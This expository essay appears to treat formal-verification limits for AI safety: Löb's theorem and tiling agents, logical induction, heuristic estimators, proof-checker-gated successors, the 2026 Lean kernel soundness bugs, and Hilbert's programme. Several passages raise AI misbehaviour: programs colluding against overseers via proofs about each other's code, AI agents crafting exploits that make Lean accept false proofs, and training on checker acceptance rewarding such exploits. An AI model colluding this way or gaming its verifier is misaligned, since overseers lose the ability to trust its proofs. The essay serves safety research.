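The reverse, Assert(A) → A, is not an axiom. The logic is constructive, so "Assert(A) or not Assert(A)" is not an axiom either. Another axiom states that all the main axioms of the system are assertible. The system can then prove about itself that

Prov(A) → Assert(A)

for every A. It goes through a proof line by line: the axioms are assertible, and each step leads from assertible statements to another assertible statement. The system even proves that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't contradict Gödel, because the system has no way to get from "my consistency is assertible" to "I am consistent".

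One can test this with the sentence L: "L is not assertible". If L holds, then by the main rule it is assertible, which contradicts L, so L is false. If Assert(L) → L were also an axiom, then since L is false, it would follow that L is not assertible. But this is L itself, a contradiction. Without that axiom, the argument stops at "L is false".

M now gets one more rule, that whenever A permits an action, Assert(A) permits it too. If M's assistant proves A₀, then A₀ is assertible and M may act. The rule also handles the "for every n" case because, under another of Weaver's axioms, if every A(n) is assertible, then so is the statement that A(n) holds for every n.

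Weaver proves that if T is sound, his system never proves a false statement of arithmetic, and never proves that such a statement is assertible. It is not enough for T to be consistent. Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent, but Weaver's extension of it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible. The machine therefore doesn't establish that its own reasoning is reliable. Its designers have to believe that T is sound and permit the machine to act accordingly. This seems a reasonable requirement, since they would be unlikely to install T if they thought it proved falsehoods.

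A successor that acts on its own is more difficult. Here Weaver requires each agent to prove only that its action makes G assertible to some degree, where degree 2 means "it is assertible that G is assertible", and so on. The first agent's degree is κ₁, the second agent's is κ₂, and

κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, κ₃ = κ₄ + 1, …

The first agent can prove it is assertible that the second agent's action makes G assertible to degree κ₂. That amounts to degree κ₂ + 1, which is what the first agent needs. No whole numbers can satisfy all these equations, because the numbers would have to decrease forever. The system is still consistent, because any proof uses only finitely many of the equations, and large enough numbers satisfy those.

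Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also use a κ with no definite value in one of their constructions. In a discussion of *Tiling Agents with Transfinite Parametric Polymorphism* on the forum LessWrong, one reader suspected that a chain of this kind must be effectively finite, because some agent would discover that κ had run out. Another replied that the agents never discover anything about κ, so they can always build a successor. This is also a weakness, because each agent in Weaver's version could activate the next one and leave the work to it, so the procrastination paradox remains.

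### Reflection in higher-order logic

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a reflection principle into HOL4, a proof checker for higher-order logic. Their method takes a proof that a statement is provable in this logic and derives the statement itself.

Löb's theorem prevents a system without extra assumptions from proving that its own reasoning, or that of a successor using the same logic, is sound. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume that a large cardinal exists. This gives them a set big enough to build a model of higher-order logic inside higher-order logic, and everything the logic proves is true in this model. For a given statement, their software then proves that the statement means the same inside the model as outside. A system that replaces itself repeatedly needs an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals, so that each successor can reason about a smaller model than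 its predecessor did.

This improves on arguments on paper because a machine checks every step. But the result depends on axioms far stronger than those of higher-order logic, and it gives agents a way to trust proofs without establishing whether their goals are good.

### Ahrenbach's logics of knowledge

Philosophers and game theorists describe rational agents with logics in which Kφ means "the agent knows φ". The most common one, S5, assumes that whatever the agent knows is true, that it knows every theorem of the logic and every consequence of what it knows, and that if it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. These assumptions imply that if the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it.

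In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) points out that K then behaves enough like Prov for Löb's proof of his theorem to apply. That proof uses a sentence such as "If I know this sentence, then 7 is even". An agent that can consider such sentences ends up "knowing" everything, because S5 has the axiom Kφ → φ for every φ. To avoid this, Ahrenbach gives up the principle that an agent always knows what it knows. In his main logic, an agent believes φ only if it seems possible to the agent that it knows φ. In a weaker version, the agent's evidence only has to leave this possibility open.

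This blocks Löb's proof, but not a simpler argument that David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. Their argument uses the sentence "I do not know this sentence".

1. If the agent knew the sentence, it would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know it.
2. That is what the sentence states, so the logic has proved the sentence.
3. The agent knows every theorem of the logic, so it knows the sentence, which contradicts step 1.

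The argument uses only assumptions that Ahrenbach keeps, so both of his logics are inconsistent for the self-referential agents he has in mind. He tests his main logic on small models, but these contain no self-referential sentences. Repairing the logics would also require weakening the principle that knowledge is true or the principle that agents know every theorem. Ahrenbach considers giving up the first and says this would need a robust philosophical defence.

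### Agents that search only for short proofs

Real agents have limited time, but restricting them to short proofs doesn't remove the obstacle. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses Andrew Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let φ(k) be a statement about a number k. Suppose a theory proves that, for all large enough k, if φ(k) has a proof of length at most k, then φ(k) is true. Then, for all large enough k, φ(k) has a proof of length at most k.

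This version can also be used to show that two programs will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose a program reads its opponent's code, searches for a proof of length at most k that the opponent will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. When it plays a copy of itself, the copy will find such a proof if there is one, so the statement "the copy cooperates" is true whenever it has a proof of length at most k. The bounded theorem then implies that the statement does have such a proof when k is large enough, so both programs cooperate. Agents that want to work together could use this method, but AI systems that can read each other's code might also use it to collude against their overseers.

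### Logical induction

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities. One reason is that uncertainty accumulates. If a formal system proves A and proves "if A, then B", it also proves B. But an agent that is 90% sure of A and 90% sure of "if A, then B" may be only 80% sure of B, so an argument that chains such steps no longer establishes its conclusion.

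Ordinary probability theory assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no computer does. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a replacement called logical induction. It treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Each day the algorithm sets new prices while a theorem prover settles more statements. Traders buy and sell tickets using strategies that a computer can run reasonably fast (in polynomial time). The algorithm chooses its prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices contained a pattern of errors that a fast program could detect, some trader would exploit it, so such patterns disappear over time.

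One consequence is that the agent trusts its later beliefs. Roughly, if it learns only that its probability for a statement will be above p on some later day, its probability for that statement now should be at least about p. For example, if it learns only that it will be more than 90% sure of a statement next year, it should be at least about 90% sure now. This also works for statements about the agent itself. The agent's probability for the sentence "today's probability of this sentence is below 50%" tends towards 50%.

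Gödel's limits still apply. As time passes, the agent becomes almost certain that T has no contradiction provable in a million symbols, then in a trillion, and so on, but it never becomes certain that T has no contradiction at all.

These guarantees hold only in the long run, and we can't tell from the theory how long that is. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The algorithm is also far too slow to use in practice. Self-trust is about the agent's own later beliefs, so on its own it does not show that a successor with a different design will act well.

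### Tiling without proofs

Demski and colleagues study agents that maximise expected utility instead of acting on proofs. Their question is whether such an agent would ever want to change itself. They use updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action that it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. They prove that, under certain assumptions,

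expected utility of any self-modification ≤ expected utility of the best other action.

The agent only has to know the rule it will use to make later decisions, not what it will decide, so the result is consistent with the Vingean principle.

Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches, and the results rest on strong assumptions. They assume that a self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and that the environment can reward or punish what the agent does but not how it thinks. A world that rewarded agents for rewriting themselves in another programming language, for example, would give them a reason to do so.

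The agent must also coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice, and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red. It would do better to change itself into an agent that plans both choices together.

The most demanding assumption is that the agent's estimate of its future choice is as good as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. An unsigned web page, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to relax it. If the estimate can be too low by up to ε, the theorem still holds with an error of at most ε:

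expected utility of any self-modification ≤ expected utility of the best other action + ε.

This step is easy to confirm, because the original proof uses the assumption only once. The page also claims that an agent that learns from experience can reduce its average error to zero. Nobody appears to have reviewed that argument, and even if it is correct, a vanishing average error is a weak guarantee. An agent that makes a serious mistake on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has an average error that tends to zero, but it never stops making mistakes. If one of them is an irreversible change to its own goals, later learning can't undo it. Demski and colleagues expect that realistic theorems will always need some limits on self-modification, because an agent can't observe all the consequences of a permanent change in a finite time.

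Tiling preserves bad properties as well as good ones. An agent that satisfies the assumptions but has a harmful goal has no reason to change that goal either.

### Heuristic estimators

In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed another alternative to proof, the heuristic estimator. This is a hypothetical program that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. It presumes that things are independent unless it is given an argument to the contrary. Weaver mentions the claim that the first n digits of π contain no run of 100 nines, which one can check for each n even if there is no general reason for it. If we treat the digits as random, a run starts at any given place with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. We should then expect about 10⁻⁵⁰ runs among the first 10⁵⁰ digits, so there is almost certainly none.

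If someone finds a pattern in the digits, the estimator should revise its answer to account for it. Similarly, the estimator would treat failures of the car's two sensors as independent until someone submitted the argument about fog. Christiano and colleagues hope to apply this to neural networks, where proofs are often infeasible but one might still be able to explain why a disastrous output is unlikely.

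Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here because an estimator's answers are not presented as true, but they are also not guaranteed to be true. Someone may be able to push the estimate up or down by choosing which arguments to submit. Christiano and colleagues listed properties a good estimator should have, but did not find an algorithm with all of them. In 2024, Christiano and four co-authors argued that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, a counterpart to self-trust. They found it difficult to determine whether a given estimator meets this condition, and for two estimation problems they showed barriers to making an estimator accurate even on average.

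### Does the obstacle matter for today's AI?

Today's AI systems don't wait for a proof before they act. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* made this point in 2014, noting that recent successes in AI had come from statistical learning instead of logic. It also noted that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agents don't maximise utility. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does combine proof with utility maximisation, because it rewrites itself only when it has proved that doing so increases its expected utility. Löb's theorem is still a problem for such a machine if the benefit of a rewrite depends on what the new version will later prove.

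Schmidhuber has since worked on systems that do without such proofs. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues study coding agents that edit their own code. Earlier systems favored the versions that scored best on programming tests, assuming these would also lead to the best further improvements. Wang and colleagues found that a version's score often doesn't match its potential for further improvement, and propose a measure inspired by the biological idea of a clade, an ancestor and all its descendants. The Löbian obstacle doesn't stop these agents from changing themselves, since they don't need proofs to do so, but a high score on a programming test doesn't show that a successor has kept any safety property.

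The obstacle is most worth taking seriously when a system changes itself very often. If a system makes a million changes and we want at most a 1% chance that any of them corrupts its goals, each change can carry a risk of only about one in a hundred million. Testing would need hundreds of millions of trials without a failure to support that figure, whereas a proof could support it directly. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives a more general reason, which is that an agent that is part of the world it acts on has to reason about itself, whether or not it uses formal logic. The obstacle is a precise example of how such reasoning can fail.

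However, people may never let an AI system make a million unsupervised changes to itself. They can also keep part of the system fixed. In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about this research, one reader agreed that the obstacle matters for a system that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but was more interested in designs with a "fixed meta level", in which the learning algorithm stays the same while the AI it produces can become very powerful.

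For agents that act on proofs, the fixed part could be a proof checker that screens every agent's actions. A₂ may search for proofs however it likes, but it can take an action only if the checker accepts a proof that the action is safe. A₁ then doesn't have to prove that T is sound before handing over to A₂. The designers take responsibility for the belief that T is sound, and they let any agent build any successor whose actions must pass the same checker. Weaver similarly proposes letting the second agent think but not act, or restricting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite.

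The drawback is that the system can never improve the checker or move to a stronger theory without human approval, though that may well be an advantage in a safety mechanism. It also means every successor, however capable, depends on the same checker and axioms, so a flaw in either would affect them all.

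## How far can proof checkers be trusted?

Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, the developers of the proof checker Lean fixed eight bugs that could make it accept a proof of a false statement. People found at least five of them with the help of AI models. The bugs were in the software, and none cast doubt on Lean's axioms.

### What a kernel does and doesn't cover

In Lean, a program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against the rules of Lean's theory, whether a person or software found the proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as having only the minimum machinery needed for this. A bug in a search procedure can waste time, but it can't make a correct kernel accept a false theorem. Isabelle/HOL and Rocq work in a similar way.

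The kernel is a compiled program running on a chip, so a fault in the compiler or the hardware could affect its answer. It also relies on GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers. Versions of GMP before 6.3.0 have bugs that can, in rare cases, make Lean produce wrong results. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) notes that the official portable Linux version of Lean had been using GMP 6.1.2. Repeating the check on a different machine with different software is a good defence against such accidental errors.

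Users can also add axioms. An ordinary Lean proof needs at most three standard ones, including a form of the axiom of choice. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reader who checks the list can easily find any additions, including "sorry", a placeholder for a step that nobody has proved yet. A user can also run a long calculation as compiled code, which is much faster than having the kernel work through it, and Lean then accepts the answer as an axiom. According to the Lean Language Reference, each such calculation now appears in the list as a separate axiom.

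Compiled code can differ from its mathematical definition. The security company Trail of Bits showed a tiny, meaningless "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean 4.33.1 had marked as checked. According to the company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the kernel was not at fault. The "proof" exploited a function that cuts pieces out of strings. The function's compiled version did not match its definition, and the next release of Lean fixed the mismatch.

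### The Lean bugs of 2026

A Lean file can contain programs that run in the same process as the kernel while Lean checks the file, so a malicious file can tamper with the result. For proofs from untrusted sources, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator. The user supplies a trusted file with the theorem's statement, and comparator checks that the untrusted file proves exactly this statement using only permitted axioms. Comparator can also pass the proof to nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, according to Reservoir, Lean's package index.

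These are the five bugs that people found with AI:

| First fixed in | Error in Lean | Found by | Did another check catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | Allowed undefined variables in one kind of declaration | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, comparator |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | Skipped some arguments in definitions of data types | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Only an up-to-date nanoda |
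| 4.33.1 (21 August) | Gave answers about equality that depended on earlier questions | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | Yes, nanoda |
| 4.33.1 | Could treat a proposition as data | Selsam, with the same models | Not nanoda, but probably Lean4Lean |
| 4.33.1 | Let a memory counter overflow | Selsam, with the same models | Yes, nanoda |

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) plays down the first bug, because a malicious program running alongside the kernel could already cheat in cruder ways. The last three were more serious, since a carefully constructed proof could exploit them without any such program. Their fixes are also in version 4.34.0, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains how each one worked.

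The equality bug is the subtlest. The kernel's equality test never accepts two different expressions as equal, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. For example, it could confirm that a = b and b = c but not that a = c. To save time, the kernel stored the equalities it had confirmed and combined them, so its answer about a and c could change from "no" to "yes" after it had checked the other two pairs. Each answer was harmless by itself, but a crafted file made the kernel generate a recursion rule whose type didn't match what the rule computed, which led to a contradiction. An OpenAI agent turned the bug into two exploits.

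The fourth bug involved the difference between proofs and data. Lean's theory treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so the kernel must prevent data from being extracted from a proof. Otherwise, someone could extract 0 from one proof and 1 from another, and conclude that 0 = 1. The kernel's check against this applies only to propositions. When the kernel couldn't determine whether something was a proposition, it assumed it wasn't instead of rejecting the file, and so skipped the check. Nanoda accepted the same bogus proof.

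### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The second bug became public through the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture states that if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, we eventually reach 1. On 25 July, Kumar, who had worked on the reflection principle for HOL4, published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted.

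skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length the Lean developers' account, which traces the bug to nested data types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel replaces the inner type with a simpler auxiliary one. If the original definition had an unused parameter, this step removed it, so the kernel never checked what was in it. An invalid expression hidden there could be used to prove any statement.

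The file also got past a week-old version of nanoda, which did inspect the hidden expression but accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and nanoda's fix came out a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and the developers had a fix within an hour. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) used the flaw to prove 0 = 1 and warned that re-checking with an independent kernel had not been enough. The developers reply that re-checking still works if both kernels are up to date, because the attack needed a separate bug in each. Both points seem fair, but a user who checked the file on 25 July with the latest official kernel was protected only if they had updated nanoda,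 the independent kernel, within the last few days.

No genuine theorem appears to have depended on any of these bugs. The release notes report no such theorem and describe the last three bugs as requiring deliberately constructed input. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the Collatz bug either, because Lean checks the hidden expression before it reaches the kernel. Brossard still advises organisations that use Lean for security to re-check their existing proofs with a corrected kernel, which takes little effort compared with writing the proofs.

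Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, said that "this is going to keep happening" because AI models are very good at exploiting kernel bugs. Nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3, but mathematicians who want to prove a theorem have little reason to look for such bugs. Training an AI system to produce whatever the checker accepts rewards exploits as much as proofs.

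### The theory behind the kernel

Even a perfect kernel shows only that a statement follows from Lean's theory, so the theory must also be consistent. Lean sorts its types into an infinite sequence of universes, each containing the one before. In 2019 Mario Carneiro proved that this theory is consistent if, for every whole number n, ZFC is consistent with the axiom that there are n inaccessible cardinals.

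His proof interprets Lean's types as sets. Each universe becomes the collection of all sets that appear before some inaccessible stage, and a proposition becomes a set with one member if it is true and none if it is false. A Lean proof is finite, so it mentions only finitely many universes, and interpreting it requires only finitely many inaccessible cardinals. A contradiction in Lean would therefore give a contradiction in ZFC with some finite number of inaccessible cardinals. The converse also holds, because Lean can construct a model of ZFC with any given finite number of them, so no weaker assumption would be enough.

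Carneiro's proof covers the logic of Lean 3. Henrik Böving wrote in a Lean forum discussion (Philogy, 2024) that Sebastian Ullrich's doctoral thesis sketches how the argument would change for Lean 4. One change in Lean 4 was to move nested data types into the kernel, and the Collatz bug was in that part of the kernel.

Other proof checkers need different assumptions:

| Checker | Theory | Strength |
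|---|---|---|
| Isabelle/HOL | Higher-order logic with an infinite set and choice | ZFC proves it consistent |
| Metamath's main library | ZFC, with a stronger axiom available | ZFC for nearly all theorems |
| Lean | Type theory with endlessly many universes | ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals, for every n |
| Mizar | Tarski–Grothendieck set theory | ZFC with inaccessible cardinals above every size |

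The seL4 proof, which uses Isabelle/HOL, therefore rests on the weakest theory in the table. But a weak theory doesn't protect users from mistakes in how a checker handles definitions. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu described how Isabelle/HOL had failed to detect some circular definitions of types and constants, which allowed users to derive a contradiction. They proved that a stricter check on definitions prevents this.

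For a claim that a program never does something forbidden, differences in strength between the checkers' theories probably matter less than bugs in the checkers themselves. A proof of such a claim requires only that the theory be consistent, and logicians have looked for contradictions in these theories for decades without finding any. In Lean's software, however, people found eight soundness bugs in a month.

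### More kernels

*Lean4Lean* (2024), which presents Carneiro's kernel written in Lean itself, argues that tests are a poor way to find soundness bugs because they usually occur where the developers never thought to test. It recommends independent checkers instead, and their number has grown. Breitner (2026), who runs a public comparison called the Lean Kernel Arena, counted three complete kernels in February. A later round, Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, lists at least nine alternatives to the official kernel that accept all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. One of them, Nanoda, checked the library in 16 minutes, while the official kernel took 34. A kernel that accepted every file would also pass this test, so the Arena includes false proofs that a kernel must reject.

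Two kernels that fail independently will rarely fail together, but an attacker who can search for a failure in both could make them do so. The kernels also have to differ. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that Lean4Lean is derived from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. It did share the Collatz bug, because Carneiro had copied the official method for handling data types.

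A more ambitious remedy is to prove the kernel correct. Carneiro is working towards this for Lean4Lean, but the Collatz bug shows that no proof yet covered its treatment of data types. Other systems are further along. Candle, a version of the checker HOL Light, has a proof that extends down to its machine code, so its users don't have to trust the compiler. A project for Rocq has verified a type checker for most of its theory, but has to assume an important property of that theory, because Gödel's second theorem prevents Rocq from proving it. Both proofs must themselves be checked by a kernel. This circularity is limited, because a bug in that kernel would do damage only if it affected this particular proof, and another kernel can check the proof as well.

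Translating a proof into another checker helps protect against errors in the first checker's theory as well as in its program. In 2018 François Thiré translated a library of arithmetic, including Fermat's little theorem, from the checker Matita into several others, among them Lean and the HOL family. He could do this because the proofs used only principles that all the systems share. A proof that uses many of Lean's universes may have no translation into Isabelle/HOL. Translated libraries are also awkward to combine with existing ones, which may define the same objects differently. But for an important safety theorem about whole numbers, a second proof in a weaker system would remove the dependence on both Lean's kernel and its inaccessible cardinals.

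### What the checked statement means

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Lean would reject a proof with a wrong sign in one of its steps, but it could accept a correct proof of a theorem whose statement has the wrong sign.

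Kang and Kim point out that OpenAI's list of these Lean versions gives its review status as "unchecked". The statements may all be right, but Lean's acceptance can't show that they are. One of the results is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, that a certain function ζ(s) is never zero when the real part of s is greater than 7/8. To check that the Lean statement matches this, a reader has to look up Mathlib's definition of ζ. The usual function has no value at s = 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives ζ(1) a value of about −0.98, which happens to be harmless. If Mathlib had instead set ζ(1) = 0, as it does for 1/0, the statement would be false as written.

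Conventions like these could make a safety theorem worthless. Suppose an engineer uses natural numbers to state that a robot's distance from an obstacle, minus its stopping distance, is never below zero. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 30 − 40 = 0. The theorem is then true of every robot, including one that can't stop before it hits the obstacle.

Software can find some of these problems. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that checks whether a theorem depends on an unproved step and picks out the Lean statements that might correspond to each theorem in a paper. A language model then judges whether those statements match the theorem. This is useful for a catalogue with hundreds of results, but the model's judgement is not a proof.

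People can also check the statements by reading them. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), AI agents wrote all the Lean code for a difficult result in quantum complexity theory. The human team and an author of the original paper then audited the main theorem and every definition it depends on, down to Lean's most basic concepts. They looked for extra assumptions and weakened conclusions, and relied on Lean's kernel to check the proof.

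## Can doubtful axioms be justified, or replaced by safer ones?

A bug-free kernel and a well-stated theorem are no help if the axioms contradict each other, and mathematicians have been wrong about axioms before. In 1902 Gottlob Frege was about to publish the second volume of a work that derived arithmetic from a few logical laws. Bertrand Russell then wrote to him that the laws were inconsistent. One of them in effect allowed any property to define a set, and Russell chose the property "is not a member of itself":

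R = {x : x ∉ x}

A set x belongs to R exactly when x doesn't belong to itself. Taking R for x gives

R ∈ R ⇔ R ∉ R,

which is a contradiction. Frege's theory therefore proved every statement. A flawless proof checker for it would have accepted a proof that any given program is safe.

ZFC avoids Russell's paradox because it only lets a property select members from a set that already exists. From a set A we can form {x ∈ A : x ∉ x}, and Russell's argument then proves only that this new set isn't a member of A. This restriction blocks Russell's contradiction but doesn't prove that ZFC is consistent.

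Venkatesh writes in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines* that mathematics in this period suffered "an anxiety attack, and responded by trying to mechanize itself". Henri Poincaré, in a review of David Hilbert's 1899 book on geometry, already imagined putting the book's axioms into a "logical machine".

### Relative consistency proofs

To show that his axioms for geometry were consistent, Hilbert translated them into statements about numbers. A point becomes a pair of real numbers (x, y), and a line becomes the set of solutions of an equation such as y = 2x + 1. The axiom that exactly one line passes through any two points becomes a fact about equations. For example, y = 2x + 1 is the only line through (0, 1) and (1, 3). The other axioms also become theorems about numbers, so a contradiction in geometry would translate into a contradiction in the theory of the real numbers.

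A relative consistency proof shows that if one theory is consistent, so is another. Gödel used the constructible universe L to give such a proof for the axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis, and Carneiro gave one for Lean. These proofs provide a finite procedure for translating any contradiction in the second theory into one in the first, so even someone who distrusts infinite sets can usually accept them.

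This method helps a safety proof when it moves the doubt to a theory that people have studied for longer. A developer who is unsure about Lean's type theory can ask instead whether ZFC with finitely many inaccessible cardinals is consistent, a question set theorists have worked on for decades. But the method never removes the doubt. Hilbert used it to make the consistency of his geometry depend on that of the real numbers, and in 1900 he put a direct proof of the real numbers' consistency second on his list of 23 open problems.

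### Hilbert's programme

Hilbert gave his full answer in 1921, after L. E. J. Brouwer and Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl had rejected much of the usual reasoning about infinity. Hilbert wanted to defend infinite mathematics using only methods its critics accepted, which he called "finitary".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* describes finitist methods as starting from rows of strokes, such as 11 and 111. Anyone can see that joining two rows in either order gives the same row. A finitist can also state that there is a prime between p + 1 and p! + 1 for a particular p, because this is shorthand for saying that at least one number in a finite list is prime. A general claim such as 1 + n = n + 1 is acceptable when it is understood as applying to any particular n that someone supplies. The claim that a program never does something forbidden has the same form.

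Simpson (1988), in *Partial Realizations of Hilbert’s Program*, divides the plan into three steps:

1. Separate out the finitary part of mathematics, which needs no defence.
2. Write down the rest, infinite sets included, as a formal theory.
3. Prove by finitary methods that this theory is consistent.

Success would have been very useful for safety proofs. A consistent theory can't prove that an unsafe program is safe, so a finitist who knew that a theory of infinite sets was consistent could accept its safety proofs without believing that infinite sets exist. Hilbert compared infinite sets to imaginary numbers, which can help to prove facts about ordinary numbers without appearing in the answer.

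For a while the plan seemed nearly complete. Wilhelm Ackermann published a consistency proof in 1924 that contained an error, and then devised a new method. In 1928 Hilbert told the International Congress of Mathematicians that only one elementary theorem was still missing. A few years later, John von Neumann found a counterexample to Ackermann's new method. Consistency proofs can contain mistakes like any other proofs, which is a good reason to have a computer check them.

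### What Gödel's second theorem left

Gödel announced his first incompleteness theorem in September 1930, with von Neumann in the audience. Both men soon independently found the second theorem, which implies that ZFC cannot prove its own consistency unless ZFC is inconsistent. Almost everyone has accepted since about 1934 that every finitary method can be carried over into ZFC. If so, any finitary proof that ZFC is consistent would also be a proof in ZFC, and the third step of Hilbert's plan fails.

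Simpson follows the philosopher William Tait in identifying finitary reasoning with primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA). This theory deals with functions that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts. PRA can't prove even Peano arithmetic consistent.

The philosopher Michael Detlefsen objected that Gödel's theorem covers only certain ways of expressing consistency. Suppose we count a text as a proof only if no shorter text proves the opposite. A theory with a short proof that 0 ≠ 1 can then prove that 0 = 1 has no "proof" in this sense, by checking that none of the shorter texts proves 0 = 1. But this can also be true and provable in an inconsistent theory, if its shortest derivation of 0 = 1 is longer than its proof that 0 ≠ 1. Anyone offered an AI system that has "proved its own consistency" should therefore check how it defines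 a proof. Chen concludes in *Whether Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Defeats Hilbert’s Program?* that the unprovability of consistency does defeat the programme as Hilbert meant it, and this seems right.

Another of Detlefsen's replies is more useful here. He argued that finitists needn't be able to prove every finitary statement that infinite mathematics proves, as long as infinite mathematics never proves a false one. A safety proof likewise requires only that the mathematics it uses never proves a false finitary statement.

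The programme also had many partial successes, according to Zach (2005) in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, and one of them is relevant to neural networks. In *Hilbert's program and RCF*, a post to a mailing list for logicians, Simpson quotes Harvey Friedman's remark that PRA proves the consistency of elementary algebra and geometry. That theory is the theory of the real numbers that Tarski's procedure decides, and it is strong enough to settle whether a ReLU network with rational weights ever gives a forbidden output. The axioms behind theorems like those about the collision-avoidance networks can therefore have the kind of justification Hilbert wanted.

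### Gentzen's proof for arithmetic

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Because of Gödel's theorem, he had to use at least one principle that Peano arithmetic can't prove. He chose induction up to an ordinal called ε₀ (epsilon-zero).

The ordinal ω comes after all the whole numbers and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Later ordinals include ω·2, ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω), and ε₀ is the first ordinal after all such towers. Every ordinal below ε₀ has a finite expression built from ω, and a program can compute which of two expressions is larger. Gentzen's principle amounts to the claim that no sequence of these expressions can decrease forever.

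Goodstein's sequences show the principle at work. In the sequence that starts from 4, we write each number in its current base and then replace the base with ω:

| Number | In its base | With ω for the base |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The numbers grow, but the ordinals shrink at every step. Since they can't shrink forever, the sequence must eventually reach 0.

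Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in Peano arithmetic. He then showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would give an endless decreasing sequence of ordinals, which is impossible, so no proof of a contradiction exists. The argument is finitary except for the principle that ordinals below ε₀ can't decrease forever.

Whether Gentzen's consistency proof makes arithmetic any safer is debatable. Gentzen called induction up to ε₀ "indisputable", while Simpson thinks it is finitary "by no stretch of the imagination". Someone who seriously doubts the induction axiom of Peano arithmetic will probably doubt induction up to ε₀ as well. Still, the proof gives a different kind of reason to trust arithmetic than the lack of any known contradiction.

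Logicians have extended the method to stronger theories, but these need larger ordinals, and the principle is harder to justify for those. Nobody has extended the method to ZFC or to the higher-order logic behind the seL4 proof. The method therefore supports the proof about the counter, but not the proofs about most of the verified software in use.

Ordinals have a more direct use in proving that a program always finishes. If we can assign an ordinal to each state of the program so that every step reduces the ordinal, the program must stop. ACL2, a proof checker that engineers have used to verify chip designs, accepts such arguments with ordinals below ε₀.

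### Adding consistency again and again

In 1939 Turing studied what happens when we repeatedly extend a theory with an axiom stating its consistency, which the theory cannot prove itself. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let Tₖ₊₁ be Tₖ plus the axiom "Tₖ is consistent". The union of all these theories is T_ω, and the process continues with T_ω₊₁, which adds the axiom "T_ω is consistent".

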